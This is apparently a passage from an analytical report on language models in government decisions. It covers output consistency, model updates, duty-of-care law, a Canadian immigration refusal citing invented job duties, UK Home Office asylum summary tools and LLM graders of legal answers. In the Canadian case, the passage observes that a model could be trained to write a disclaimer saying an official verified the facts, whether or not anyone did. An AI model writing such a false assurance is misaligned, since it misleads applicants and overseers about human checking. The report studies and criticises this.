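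These cases had divided experienced judges, and the models are now several generations old. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked current models easier questions, such as whether a contract allows someone to copy confidential information. On 30 questions, each asked 12 times in identical form, Gemini 3.5 Flash never changed an answer, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer on one question, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so on six. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the reviewer in each of 774 incomplete code reviews had admitted that the review was incomplete. It judged each review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them.

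A model may still decide the same borderline application differently from one attempt to the next. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to approve or deny requests under paraphrased public policies. The researchers found 65 requests that it approved in some but not all of four attempts. They were looking for such requests, so the number does not show how common they are. Rankings of people may be even less stable. In *Street-Level AI* (2025), models ranked the same people by priority for housing in separate runs, and the same model's rankings generally had little in common.

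Officials are inconsistent too. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai bar council and three language models marked the same 15 exam answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models. Much of the human disagreement came from two defensible readings of the marking rules. None of the 26 models in the wider study reproduced the minority reading. Replacing several officials with one model may therefore make outcomes more uniform by eliminating a reading that the law allows.

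### An agreement rate

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If 14 out of 20 runs favour one side, stability is 14/20, or 70%. For an authority, it is more informative to know how likely two people with identical files are to get the same outcome. This agreement rate compares every pair of runs:

A = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (k(k − 1))

Here k is the number of runs and nⱼ is the number of runs with outcome j. Suppose a municipality runs four applications for income support ten times each:

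| Application | Granted | Refused | Stability | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income far below the limit | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Over the limit only if a repaid loan counts as income | 3 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Partner stays for half the week | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Income far above the limit | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Mean** | | | 0.80 | 0.74 |

For the repaid loan, A = (3 × 2 + 7 × 6) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or 0.53. Two people in that position have little more than an even chance of getting the same outcome, though this is not obvious from a stability of 0.70. The mean depends heavily on the mix of files. Adding a hundred easy applications would raise it close to 1 without helping anyone who had repaid a loan, so the municipality should report the rate for borderline files separately.

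Ten runs can miss a rare deviation. If a model gives a different outcome in 5% of runs, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it won't appear in ten runs. Consistent answers can also be wrong. Zhang and colleagues asked one question about each of 93 more contracts in four formats, three times per format. Jev, a model built for structured choices, gave the same answer every time for 84 contracts, but 17 of those answers were wrong.

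### Why a fixed seed is not enough

A language model normally chooses each word by a weighted random draw. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and at 0 the model should always choose the most likely word. The computer generates its random draws from a number called the seed, so reusing the seed should reproduce the same text.

In practice, neither a temperature of 0 nor a fixed seed guarantees the same output for the same input. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model extracted the legal issues from the same court judgments twice, with the temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. It found 78 issues the first time and 83 the second, and only 63 matched. According to Blair-Stanek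 and Van Durme, one possible cause is that a supplier's computers add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

Even a seed that worked perfectly would make the outcome repeatable but not foreseeable. Suppose the municipality always uses seed 42 and the model refuses the woman's application, but would have granted it with seed 43. An official or a court's expert who runs the file again gets the same refusal. The woman still could not have predicted it in March, because nothing in the statute or in her circumstances favours 42 over 43. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody case by tossing a coin. A video of the toss would have shown the same result at every replay, but the parents could not have foreseen that result.

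Real applicants do not submit identical files either, so Zhang and colleagues compared 12 identical requests with 12 that kept the contract and the question but changed which other questions the model saw and how it had to arrange its answers. The table shows on how many of the 30 questions each model gave the same answer all 12 times.

| Model | Identical requests | Varied requests |
|---|---|---|
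| Jev | 29 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 29 | 23 |

Sonnet's accuracy was slightly higher on the varied requests, so an authority that looked only at accuracy would have missed the change. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found more generally that a model can become more stable under repetition while becoming less stable under rewording. To test foreseeability, an authority should calculate the agreement rate across versions of a file that differ only in ways the law ignores, such as document order.

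The quality of an applicant's arguments also affects the outcome. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had four models argue opposite sides of 15 cases that had split appeal judges, and tested 20 model configurations as the judge. Sides were assigned at random, yet in the most unequal pairing the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. Arguments should have some influence, since a hearing would be pointless if they never changed the outcome. But an applicant who writes her own objection can't foresee much if a better writer would have got a different result in the same case.

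### Reducing ambiguity in the rules

Part of the disagreement comes from the rule itself. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, borrowed methods that US lawyers use to interpret statutes. They wrote 12 interpretive strategies, among them a narrow reading that stays close to the words and a broad reading that follows the purpose. A model then judged whether a conversation complied with a rule, once under each strategy. They measured the disagreement as entropy:

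D = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here p(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. D is 0 if all 12 agree, 0.81 if they split nine to three, and 1 if they split six to six.

One way to reduce D is to tell every interpreter which strategy to use. He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from an earlier version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five open models apply them to real chatbot conversations. On 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the five rules with the most disagreement, naming a strategy usually reduced it, although only a few strategies helped with one of those rules.

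Another way is to rewrite the rule. He and colleagues had a model propose new wordings and kept those with the lowest average entropy, then asked seven people whether the meaning had changed substantially. On 5,000 new conversations, entropy fell sharply for all five rules they rewrote:

| Original | Rewritten | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruelty | "not promote or condone" it | 0.265 → 0.027 |
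| "respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm" | 0.413 → 0.033 |

Most of the annotators saw no substantial shift in these versions, but the first two rewritings turn a duty to do something into a duty to refrain. A chatbot's answer about baking bread plainly does not condone torture, but interpreters can disagree about whether it opposes torture. They agree more on the rewritten rule partly because it requires less. A municipality that changed "help applicants complete their file" to "do not obstruct applicants" would also get more agreement, but it would breach its duty. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a rewritten rule still matches the rule-maker's intent.

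The measurement is useful even without automatic rewriting. An authority could have a model apply a rule to test files under all 12 strategies and find where D is high. For the Sunday drive, this sentence would help: "A daily driving time belongs to the week in which it starts." Only the EU legislator can add that to the regulation. A Dutch municipality that finds a similar gap in its own practice, such as whether a repaid loan counts as income, can settle the point in a policy rule (*beleidsregel*), a published statement of how it will use a power. Putting such a clarification only in the model's instructions would make outcomes consistent, but applicants could not foresee them.

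### When the model changes

An authority's practice can change without anyone there deciding to change it. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reassigned the names "deepseek-chat" and "deepseek-reasoner", which customers' software used to request a model, to a newer model called V4-Flash. Software that kept using the old names would then have received answers from a different model, even if nobody had changed the instructions given to the model.

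The new model may apply the same rule differently. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested six models on 36 Korean support dialogues in which a client mentioned only indirectly a situation covered by an exception. Between 43% and 92% of verdicts followed the literal reading of the rule, depending on the model. Five of the six models gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated requests, so most of the difference lay between models. If the woman writes that a friend "paid her back" in March, without using the word "loan", one version of the municipality's model might not count the money as income, while the next does.

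A model can also apply law retroactively by using current statutes for events that came before them. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Chinese civil judgments from the years after a new Civil Code took effect in 2021. In half of the cases, the courts had applied older statutes, usually because the relevant events came before the code. Models received a score between 0 and 1 for identifying the right provisions in the right version. In the main test, each of the nine models scored above 0.70 when the new code applied but below 0.25 when an older statute did, mostly because they cited the new code anyway.

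Lack of knowledge does not explain this, since the same models correctly identified which statute a provision came from in at least 88% of questions. A brief instruction to consider the timing of events and retroactivity, which stated no rule, raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score from 0.135 to 0.474. An authority should therefore include such an instruction whenever a statute has changed, and test the result, because the improved score is still less than half the maximum.

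Huang and colleagues' results also suggest how a model update can affect the treatment of cases. At the highest effort setting, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.014 on old-law cases and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323. On new-law cases, the score fell from 0.820 to 0.717. An authority that switched from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5.5 would treat old-law cases mostly better but new-law cases worse.

The authority first needs a record of which model produced each draft, including the exact version, the instructions, the settings, the documents supplied and the date. A name such as "latest" is not enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) requested "jev-latest" in its main runs without logging which version answered, and had to infer the version from a separate test that day. A record lets an applicant's lawyer see that two refusals came from different versions. The authority also has to keep the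 original output, because nobody can rerun a model that the supplier has withdrawn.

Before an update, the authority can run a regression test, in which the old and new versions process the same set of files and someone examines every outcome that changed. Comparing only overall accuracy would miss changes that cancel each other out. In one of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons, a small Qwen model gave 68 correct answers out of 90 both before and after a change in the request, although nine answers had changed. Four were corrections, four were new errors, and one replaced a wrong answer with another wrong answer. The authority also needs to know how often two runs of the old version differ. If they differ on 3% of files and the old and new versions differ on 9%, the update probably accounts for most, but not all, of the difference.

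If the test shows that the model now interprets a rule differently, the authority has to decide whether it wants that change. It can keep the old interpretation by adding an instruction. Otherwise it needs a transition rule that sets the date from which the new interpretation applies and what happens to pending applications. For example, the authority could publish the new interpretation and apply it only to income earned after publication, so that people can still adjust their hours. Guintchev and colleagues note that, under the protection of legitimate expectations, authorities must observe their own earlier practice and promises or justify a change of criteria.

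A transition rule should not preserve an unlawful practice at an applicant's expense. If the old version wrongly counted repaid loans as income, the municipality should correct this at once and review the refusals it has sent, using the version records to identify which ones to reopen. For a lawful change, the municipality may need both versions for a few months. It can arrange this itself if it runs an open model on its own machines, but with a hosted model it has to agree on the overlap with the supplier in the contract.

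## Proper care

The woman told the municipality that €300 of her March income was a repaid loan. Whether the municipality took proper care depends on what an official did with that information before refusing her.

### What the law requires

Several articles of the Awb specify steps within the general duty in article 3:2. Applicants must supply the information they can reasonably obtain (article 4:2). If something is missing, the authority must give the applicant a chance to complete the application before setting it aside (article 4:5). Before refusing an application because of facts about the applicant that differ from what the applicant supplied, the authority must usually hear the applicant (article 4:7). Article 4:12 makes an exception for many decisions about money, which an authority can correct afterwards. The municipality may therefore be able to refuse the woman without hearing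 her first, but it must still gather the relevant facts about the €300.

The leading EU case, *Technische Universität München* (1991), concerned an electron microscope that the university had imported from Japan. Scientific instruments were exempt from customs duty if nobody in the Community made an equivalent. The European Commission decided that an equivalent existed, on the advice of a group of experts. The Court of Justice held that an institution with discretion must examine "carefully and impartially all the relevant aspects of the individual case". It found no sign that the experts had the technical knowledge the question required, yet the Commission always followed their advice because it had no other source of information. The Court declared the decision invalid because the Commission had failed in its duty of care by relying on advisers without checking that they were competent.

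English law has a similar duty of inquiry, from the *Tameside* case of 1976, which Huq (2026) recounts in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*. A newly elected council wanted to keep its grammar schools, which meant selecting pupils quickly while teachers threatened not to cooperate. The Secretary of State thought this unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the previous council's plan for comprehensive schools. Lord Diplock asked whether the Secretary of State had considered the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The Secretary of State knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without them.

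The courts apply this duty leniently. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a group that included distant relatives of Richard III wanted the government to consult more widely on where to rebury him. The court held that the authority primarily decides what to investigate and how far. A court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The missing information has to be so central that the decision is irrational without it. As Huq notes, the Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion. In that case, the court held that the Home Office had to put its suspicion of dishonesty to migrants whose declared earnings did not match their tax returns before refusing their applications.

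### A refusal with the wrong job in it

In February 2026 Canada's immigration department refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing who was doing research at McMaster University. The refusal letter said that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming (Powell 2026, *When AI gets it wrong*). The Toronto Star, which broke the story in March, reported that the letter described those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels" and programming (quoted in Slashdot, *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*). Adé had never done this work or claimed to.

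Someone who had only the letter would have thought it was quite good. It gave a ground for refusal and the facts behind it, and the robot panels made it look as if somebody had read the file closely. The mistake would have been obvious only to someone who also had the application.

A disclaimer at the bottom of the letter said that an officer had verified all generated content, and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. The letter would have earned a point for this under a rubric with the item "confirms that an official checked the facts". But a developer could easily train a model to write that disclaimer in every letter, whether or not anyone had opened the file.

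Adé's lawyer believes that the system made up the duties. That is likely, but they could also have come from another applicant's file. The lawyer told the Star, "I would love to see what the officer saw." *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (Peoples Gazette, 2026) reports that the department maintained that a human officer had made the decision, and that it reopened the file after the lawyer asked it to reconsider. Under article 4:7 of the Awb, a Dutch authority would normally have had to show Adé the conflicting job description before refusing, and she could have corrected it in one sentence.

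### Criteria for the process

A specification for proper care therefore has to cover what happens between the application and the letter. The legal tests yield five criteria, most of which place requirements on both the model and the authority.

| Criterion | What a developer can reward | What the authority has to arrange |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Missing facts requested | Noticing the gap and drafting the question | Sending the question and waiting for the answer |
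| 2. Contradictions flagged | Showing the conflicting passages side by side | Finding out which one is right |
| 3. Sources traced to the file | Giving the page and passage for each fact | Supplying the complete file |
| 4. Uncertainty passed on | Marking what the file does not settle | Getting the warning to the person who signs |
| 5. Official's checking recorded | Nothing | Logging what the official opened, changed and rejected |

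A developer can train the first criterion by removing documents from complete files. Suppose the developer takes 200 income support files and removes a decisive document, such as the March payslip, from 100 of them. The model should ask for the document in those files and should not ask for anything in the other 100. The score subtracts the rate of needless requests from the rate of gaps found:

J = (gaps found / files with a gap) − (needless requests / complete files)

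A model that always asks for more scores 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a model that never asks. One that finds 90 of the gaps and makes 10 needless requests scores 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The score subtracts needless requests because no legal test requires every possible inquiry, and an applicant who keeps getting requests for documents may give up. An authority could weigh a missed gap more heavily where the consequences are severe, as in asylum cases.

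For the second criterion, the developer can insert a contradiction, such as a payslip and a bank statement with different amounts for March. The model should report both amounts, even if one seems more plausible. For the third criterion, code can check that a quoted passage is on the page the model cites, but a grader still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. For example, a bank statement may show a €300 payment from a friend without showing that it was income. This criterion would probably have caught the error in Adé's letter, because no page of her application described robot panels.

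Rewarding the model for flagging uncertainty is harder. If it gets points for every warning, it will put one on every page, and officials will stop reading them. The authority can test whether the warnings are informative by comparing error rates for findings with and without a warning. If 20% of the findings with warnings turn out to be wrong and only 1% of the others, officials know which ones to check most carefully. If both rates are 5%, the warnings don't help them decide what to check.

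All these exercises use gaps and contradictions that a tester thought of. Before the woman wrote to the municipality about the loan, her file contained every document on the list and no contradictions. Only she knew what the €300 was, and no training on the file would have revealed it. The authority's procedure therefore still has to include an open question to the applicant before a refusal with serious consequences.

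The fifth criterion is entirely up to the authority. A log can prove that nobody opened a page, though not that an official who opened it understood it. In Adé's case, a log could also have shown whether the officer saw her employment documents or only a generated description of them.

### The Home Office pilot

The UK's Home Office uses two language model tools in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation turns the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to 50 pages or more, into a short summary. Asylum Policy Search finds and summarises the department's notes on conditions in the countries people have fled. Neither tool proposes an outcome. They do affect what the official knows, however, and a joint legal opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), points out that both write new text instead of indexing the original, so they may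 filter out facts that matter to the claim. (Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against the tools.)

The Home Office tested both tools in 2024 and published the results in *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It tried the summary tool in two decision-making units for two periods of eight weeks. The test group had 60 officials in the first period and 45 in the second, and the comparison group had 15 each time. In the other test, 50 officials had the search tool and 30 did not.

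| | Summary tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Measure of accuracy | Specialists removed 9% of summaries | 5% of surveyed users not confident in its accuracy |

The 23 minutes saved were 32% of the time officials had spent reviewing a transcript, which implies the average fell from about 72 minutes to 49. The department also checked a sample of decisions with its usual quality assessment and found a similar proportion acceptable in both groups. No reviewer attributed a faulty decision to the summary tool.

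These results provide little evidence about whether officials notice errors, because technical specialists read every summary first and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. This screening could easily be why decision quality stayed the same, and quality might have changed if those summaries had been left in.

Even the summaries that passed may have contained mistakes. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2025) cites a news report that half of the caseworkers who tested the tool said it had given them incorrect information. If so, caseworkers spotted some errors that the specialists had missed, which is some evidence for human checking. In the department's own survey, which only 26 users answered, 23% (about six people) were not fully confident in the summaries.

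To keep the pilot technically simple, the department left out references showing where in the transcript each summary's information came from. Some officials said this was why they saved little time. The omission also slowed checking, since an official who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

The Home Office interviewed users to check for overreliance. None thought the summary had influenced their decision or could do so. But it held only 11 interviews about this tool, and someone who overlooks a fact because a summary left it out has no way of knowing they missed it.

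### After the pilot

All asylum decision-makers got the search tool in July 2025 and the summary tool in April 2026. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, draws on ministers' answers and replies to freedom of information requests. It reports that the department's experts checked 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July, and that the error rate in their samples was higher than in the pilot.

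Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* gives the numbers behind this. The experts checked 203 summaries, and 22% failed. They checked 56 a second time, and 30 of those failed again, or 15% of the whole sample. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so the 0.3% is 203 divided by an estimated 70,000 cases in those months.

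The 22% is less comparable with the pilot's 9% than it looks. The pilot's figure counted summaries that were inaccurate or lacked information. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the department's later definition, under which a summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores 2 or below for factual consistency, so a correct but unhelpful summary can fail. The experts also score whether a summary includes the most important facts from the interview, but a low score on that criterion cannot make it fail. The 22% could therefore overstate the share of inaccurate summaries and also leave out many with serious omissions. Omissions are the worse problem for the duty of care, because an official can check a false sentence against the transcript, but nothing prompts them to look for a missing fact.

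The small share of summaries checked is a problem because checking a sample corrects only the summaries in it. The sample is large enough to estimate how often summaries fail. If the department drew it at random, 203 summaries are enough to put the failure rate on first review between about 17% and 28%. If 15% of all summaries were unfit for use and each of the 70,000 cases had one, officials received about 10,000 unfit summaries in four months without a specialist removing them first. Illingworth reports that the inbox for reporting problems received seven messages in the same period.

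The search tool gets even less scrutiny. In an answer published on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page, the government said that experts were continuing to test it, but in August 2026 the minister confirmed that this testing had ended.

The department's main answer is that officials do not depend on the tools. A spokesperson said that they only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information and "cannot be used in isolation", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Officials have to read all the evidence in a claim before deciding it. Illingworth objects that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, so officials save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead. This may go too far, because officials who already know the outline of an interview can read the full transcript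 faster. But skipping pages would also save time, and the pilot relied on officials' own reports, which cannot distinguish skipping from faster reading. A log of the pages they opened could show whether they skipped any.

### How much a human check adds

The number of errors that get through depends on the tool and on the person checking it. If e is the share of drafts or summaries with a serious error and d is the share of those errors that officials notice, then:

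Share of cases with an unnoticed error = e × (1 − d)

If e is 15%, officials who notice nine in ten errors leave an unnoticed error in 1.5% of cases, or about 1,050 of 70,000. If they notice half, that rises to 7.5%, or about 5,250 cases. Many of these errors would not change the outcome, but in an asylum case, one that does could send someone back to persecution.

Nobody has published d for either country. The Home Office pilot couldn't measure it because the specialists had removed the summaries they found faulty. The Canadian refusal shows that an officer can miss an error that Adé herself saw at once, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often this happens.

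Lack of time is one possible explanation. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, the immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed cites internal figures suggesting that officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary residence application. Adé applied for permanent residence, so her officer may have had longer. Ziaie Moayyed also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output over other evidence. She argues that officers start looking for reasons to refuse once software marks a file as high-risk.

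The rules about who decides do not solve this. The Canadian department told New Canadian Media that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application, and it states in its AI strategy that officers make all refusals based on their own review. Both statements can be true of Adé's case even if a model described her job at an earlier stage and the officer then relied on that description to decide.

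An authority can run its own test to measure d. It takes closed files, puts a known error into some of the summaries, and has officials process them under normal time pressure without knowing which summaries are faulty. The authority should test omissions as well as false statements and report the results separately, because officials will probably notice fewer omissions. If officials find 45 of 50 false job descriptions but only 10 of 50 missing facts, the human check hardly works for omissions. The authority can then add source references, allow more time, or have officials read the transcript before the summary.

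Applicants could do some of this checking better than any official. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they do not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell them specifically that it has used AI. Showing them the summary would cost little compared with an appeal, although many would need a translation and some would need help.

### Inquiring into the tool itself

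So far, the inquiry has been about the applicant's case. Huq argued in December 2026 that the *Tameside* duty should also cover the AI system. If a system materially influences a decision, a reasonable authority should find out whether it is suitable for that task and how reliable it is. How much it has to find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the output. *Technische Universität München* supports the same idea in EU law. The Commission lost that case because it had relied on experts without making sure they knew enough about microscopes.

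British applicants need such a duty because the statutory safeguards against automated decisions do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the decision. Article 22C of the UK's data protection regulation has provided these safeguards since February 2026. They cover significant decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data, and include the right to contest a decision and to have a person intervene.

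Craig, whose administrative law textbook Huq discusses, would go further and make the duty to inquire more demanding when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Craig doubts that the usual test, whether any reasonable authority could have acted this way, is strict enough, and suggests that courts instead examine decisions more closely when AI puts fundamental rights or other important interests at risk. Huq replies that the existing test is adequate, because when an authority relies substantially on a system, information about its reliability may become so central that deciding without it is irrational.

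The Home Office tools show how the two approaches could lead to different results. Under the existing test, the department has a reasonable defence for the summary tool because it ran a pilot, samples the output and requires officials to read the evidence. A judge could think these steps inadequate but still be unable to say that no reasonable department would have been satisfied with them. Under Craig's approach, the judge could ask why the department kept using the tool after 22% of a sample had failed, and whether anyone had tested officials' ability to notice the failures. The defence is weaker for the search tool, because its accuracy was measured only by asking users and the expert testing has stopped.

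Huq's version is easier for a court to adopt, but it leaves applicants with a heavy burden of proof. They must discover that the authority used AI and then show what the authority failed to find out about the system. In ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the UK's information regulator ruled in June that the Home Office could withhold information about its pilot testing. Without that information, few asylum seekers could prove that the department's inquiries were irrational. The official inspector of borders and immigration, who was considering in October whether to examine the tools, would be better placed to get the evidence.

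An authority can meet the stricter version without waiting for a court to require it. Before introducing a tool, it can test the tool on the kind of files it handles, including interviews conducted through an interpreter, and measure how many planted errors its officials catch. It can repeat both tests whenever the supplier changes the model, and decide in advance what failure rate would make it withdraw the tool.

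## Whether an automated grader can recognise a legal defect

An authority that sends thousands of letters a month will probably have another language model do most of the grading. The scores measure legal compliance only if the criteria express the legal test and the grader applies them as a lawyer would. If a developer also trains a model on the scores, they must remain accurate as that model learns to raise them. Researchers have tested each of these conditions, though mostly on exam answers and medical questions.

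### Criteria that miss what matters

A letter can earn nearly full marks and still lack what its recipient needs. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) tested language models on writing the letters in which American doctors ask a health insurer to approve a treatment. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote 45 letters, one for each of 45 invented patients. The main rubric had six criteria, including clinical accuracy, the argument for the treatment and structural completeness. The models' average scores ranged from 11.69 to 11.98 out of 12.

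Awan and Raza then looked for administrative elements that insurers often need but the rubric did not list. The table shows how many of each model's 45 letters contained them.

| Element | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing code | 0 | 22 | 23 |
| Period for which approval is requested | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Place of treatment | 0 | 12 | 7 |

The prompt contained none of this information, so the models could add it only from general knowledge or by guessing. The rubric was still flawed, because it scored a letter the same with or without a requested period. Its completeness criterion covered seven other items, such as the date and a signature block. A municipality's rubric for "good letters" could similarly fail to penalise a missing notice of remedies. Awan and Raza recommend using ordinary software to fill in the administrative elements from existing databases.

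Having a model write the rubric creates further gaps. Dhole (2026), in *RubricRAG*, asked Qwen3-14B to write rubrics for questions that already had expert-written rubrics. On average, 56% of the criteria in each rubric had no close match in the other. Both figures fell to about 41% when the model was first given expert rubrics for similar questions, although its criteria then became more repetitive. On health questions, the rank correlation between scores from the model's rubrics and scores from physicians' rubrics rose from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings.

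An extra criterion is not necessarily wrong, since the experts may have forgotten something. But one of Dhole's example rubrics, for advice to a woman in labour at a rural health post, mistakenly gives minus 5 points to the item "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so safe advice would lose marks. A lawyer reviewing a generated rubric should therefore check the sign of every weight as well as the wording.

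Rubrics written by professionals can miss things too. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of automated grading of legal answers, describes JudgmentBench, an experiment in which practising attorneys judged answers that a model had written at three levels of quality. When the attorneys chose the better of two answers, their rankings closely matched the intended order (a correlation of 0.91), but their rubric scores barely did (0.15). When GPT-5.4 did the grading, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.20. Nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers, so the result is stronger evidence about them than about rubrics in general.

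An authority can't simply adopt an existing test either. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, reviewed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision. Of 518 agent benchmarks, 308 had realistic tasks, 94 of those also had tasks that form a process, and eight of those concerned the public sector. None of the eight reported both cost and fairness, which the review looked for in addition to performance.

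A language model, gpt-oss-120b, sorted the papers. Rystrøm and colleagues trust the conclusion partly because the model was generally more lenient than they were, so it should not have overlooked a benchmark that met every criterion. In their sample, however, it classed only 15.2% of papers as relevant to the public sector, compared with 23.5% for the human readers. It may have missed a few relevant papers, but only 1.9% of the benchmarks reported fairness, so one that meets every criterion is unlikely to exist. Even that benchmark would not necessarily test whether a refusal has proper reasons.

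### A judgment that failed with 88 points

Good criteria do not help if the grader misapplies them. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes. The models had to write a judgment in a case they had not seen. The official committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments. GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis and criteria from the committee's documents.

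| Part of the mark | GPT-4.1: committee / grader | Claude 4 Sonnet: committee / grader | Bielik 2.6: committee / grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| **Total, including other parts (100)** | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist, and Bielik had given its judgment an earlier date than the appeal it was deciding. The grader still gave all three nearly full marks for their use of the law. Its scores for the best and the worst differed by only five points, while the committee's differed by 29. Even the committee at first thought the judgments looked legally valid, but it changed its mind on closer reading.

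The experiment shows that a grader can miss fundamental errors even when it is given the right answer. Three judgments and one grader from 2024 are too few to show how often this happens, and a current model might do much better. The rubric made such errors easier to miss. One criterion asked for "existing, necessary and applicable laws" and was worth up to 30 points, although code could have checked separately whether each article existed. The committee failed any judgment with a fundamental error, however many points it earned, but the grader's eight criteria included no such rule.

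### How closely graders agree with lawyers

Newer legal benchmarks give more encouraging results. Several of them report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the share of matching verdicts for matches that would occur by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal consultations and exam questions, Qwen3.6-27B and three legal experts marked the answers that six models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave to 50 questions. On average, Qwen and an expert gave the same verdict on 79.4% of the criteria. Chance would produce about 50% agreement, so κ = (0.794 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.59.

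*BenGER* (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to score German case solutions on ten dimensions, such as whether the writer applied the rule to the facts. Nagl, who also worked on BenGER, compares its results with those of many other benchmarks, including Legal Research Bench, which covers US legal research.

| Benchmark | Grader | Grader against lawyers | Lawyers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LexRubric* | Qwen3.6-27B | κ = 0.59 | Not reported |
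| *BenGER* | GPT-5.4-mini | Correlation of 0.76 with the average of three | Reliability of 0.63 for one reviewer |
| Legal Research Bench | Models from three providers | κ = 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three | κ = 0.64 |

The columns measure different things, so the graders' apparent lead over the lawyers in the last two rows doesn't show that they are better. The average or majority verdict of three people contains less individual error than one person's verdict, so a single lawyer would also match it more closely than a colleague's verdict. Nagl illustrates this with a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors marked the same essays. A single professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

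Telling the grader what the task requires usually helps. In a study of German exams, GPT-5 came closest to the human marks when it had both a sample solution and the grading scheme. On the 16 public law scripts, agreement rose from 0.58 with neither to 0.91 with both. But the same documents made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders, so an authority has to repeat the test for each model it considers.

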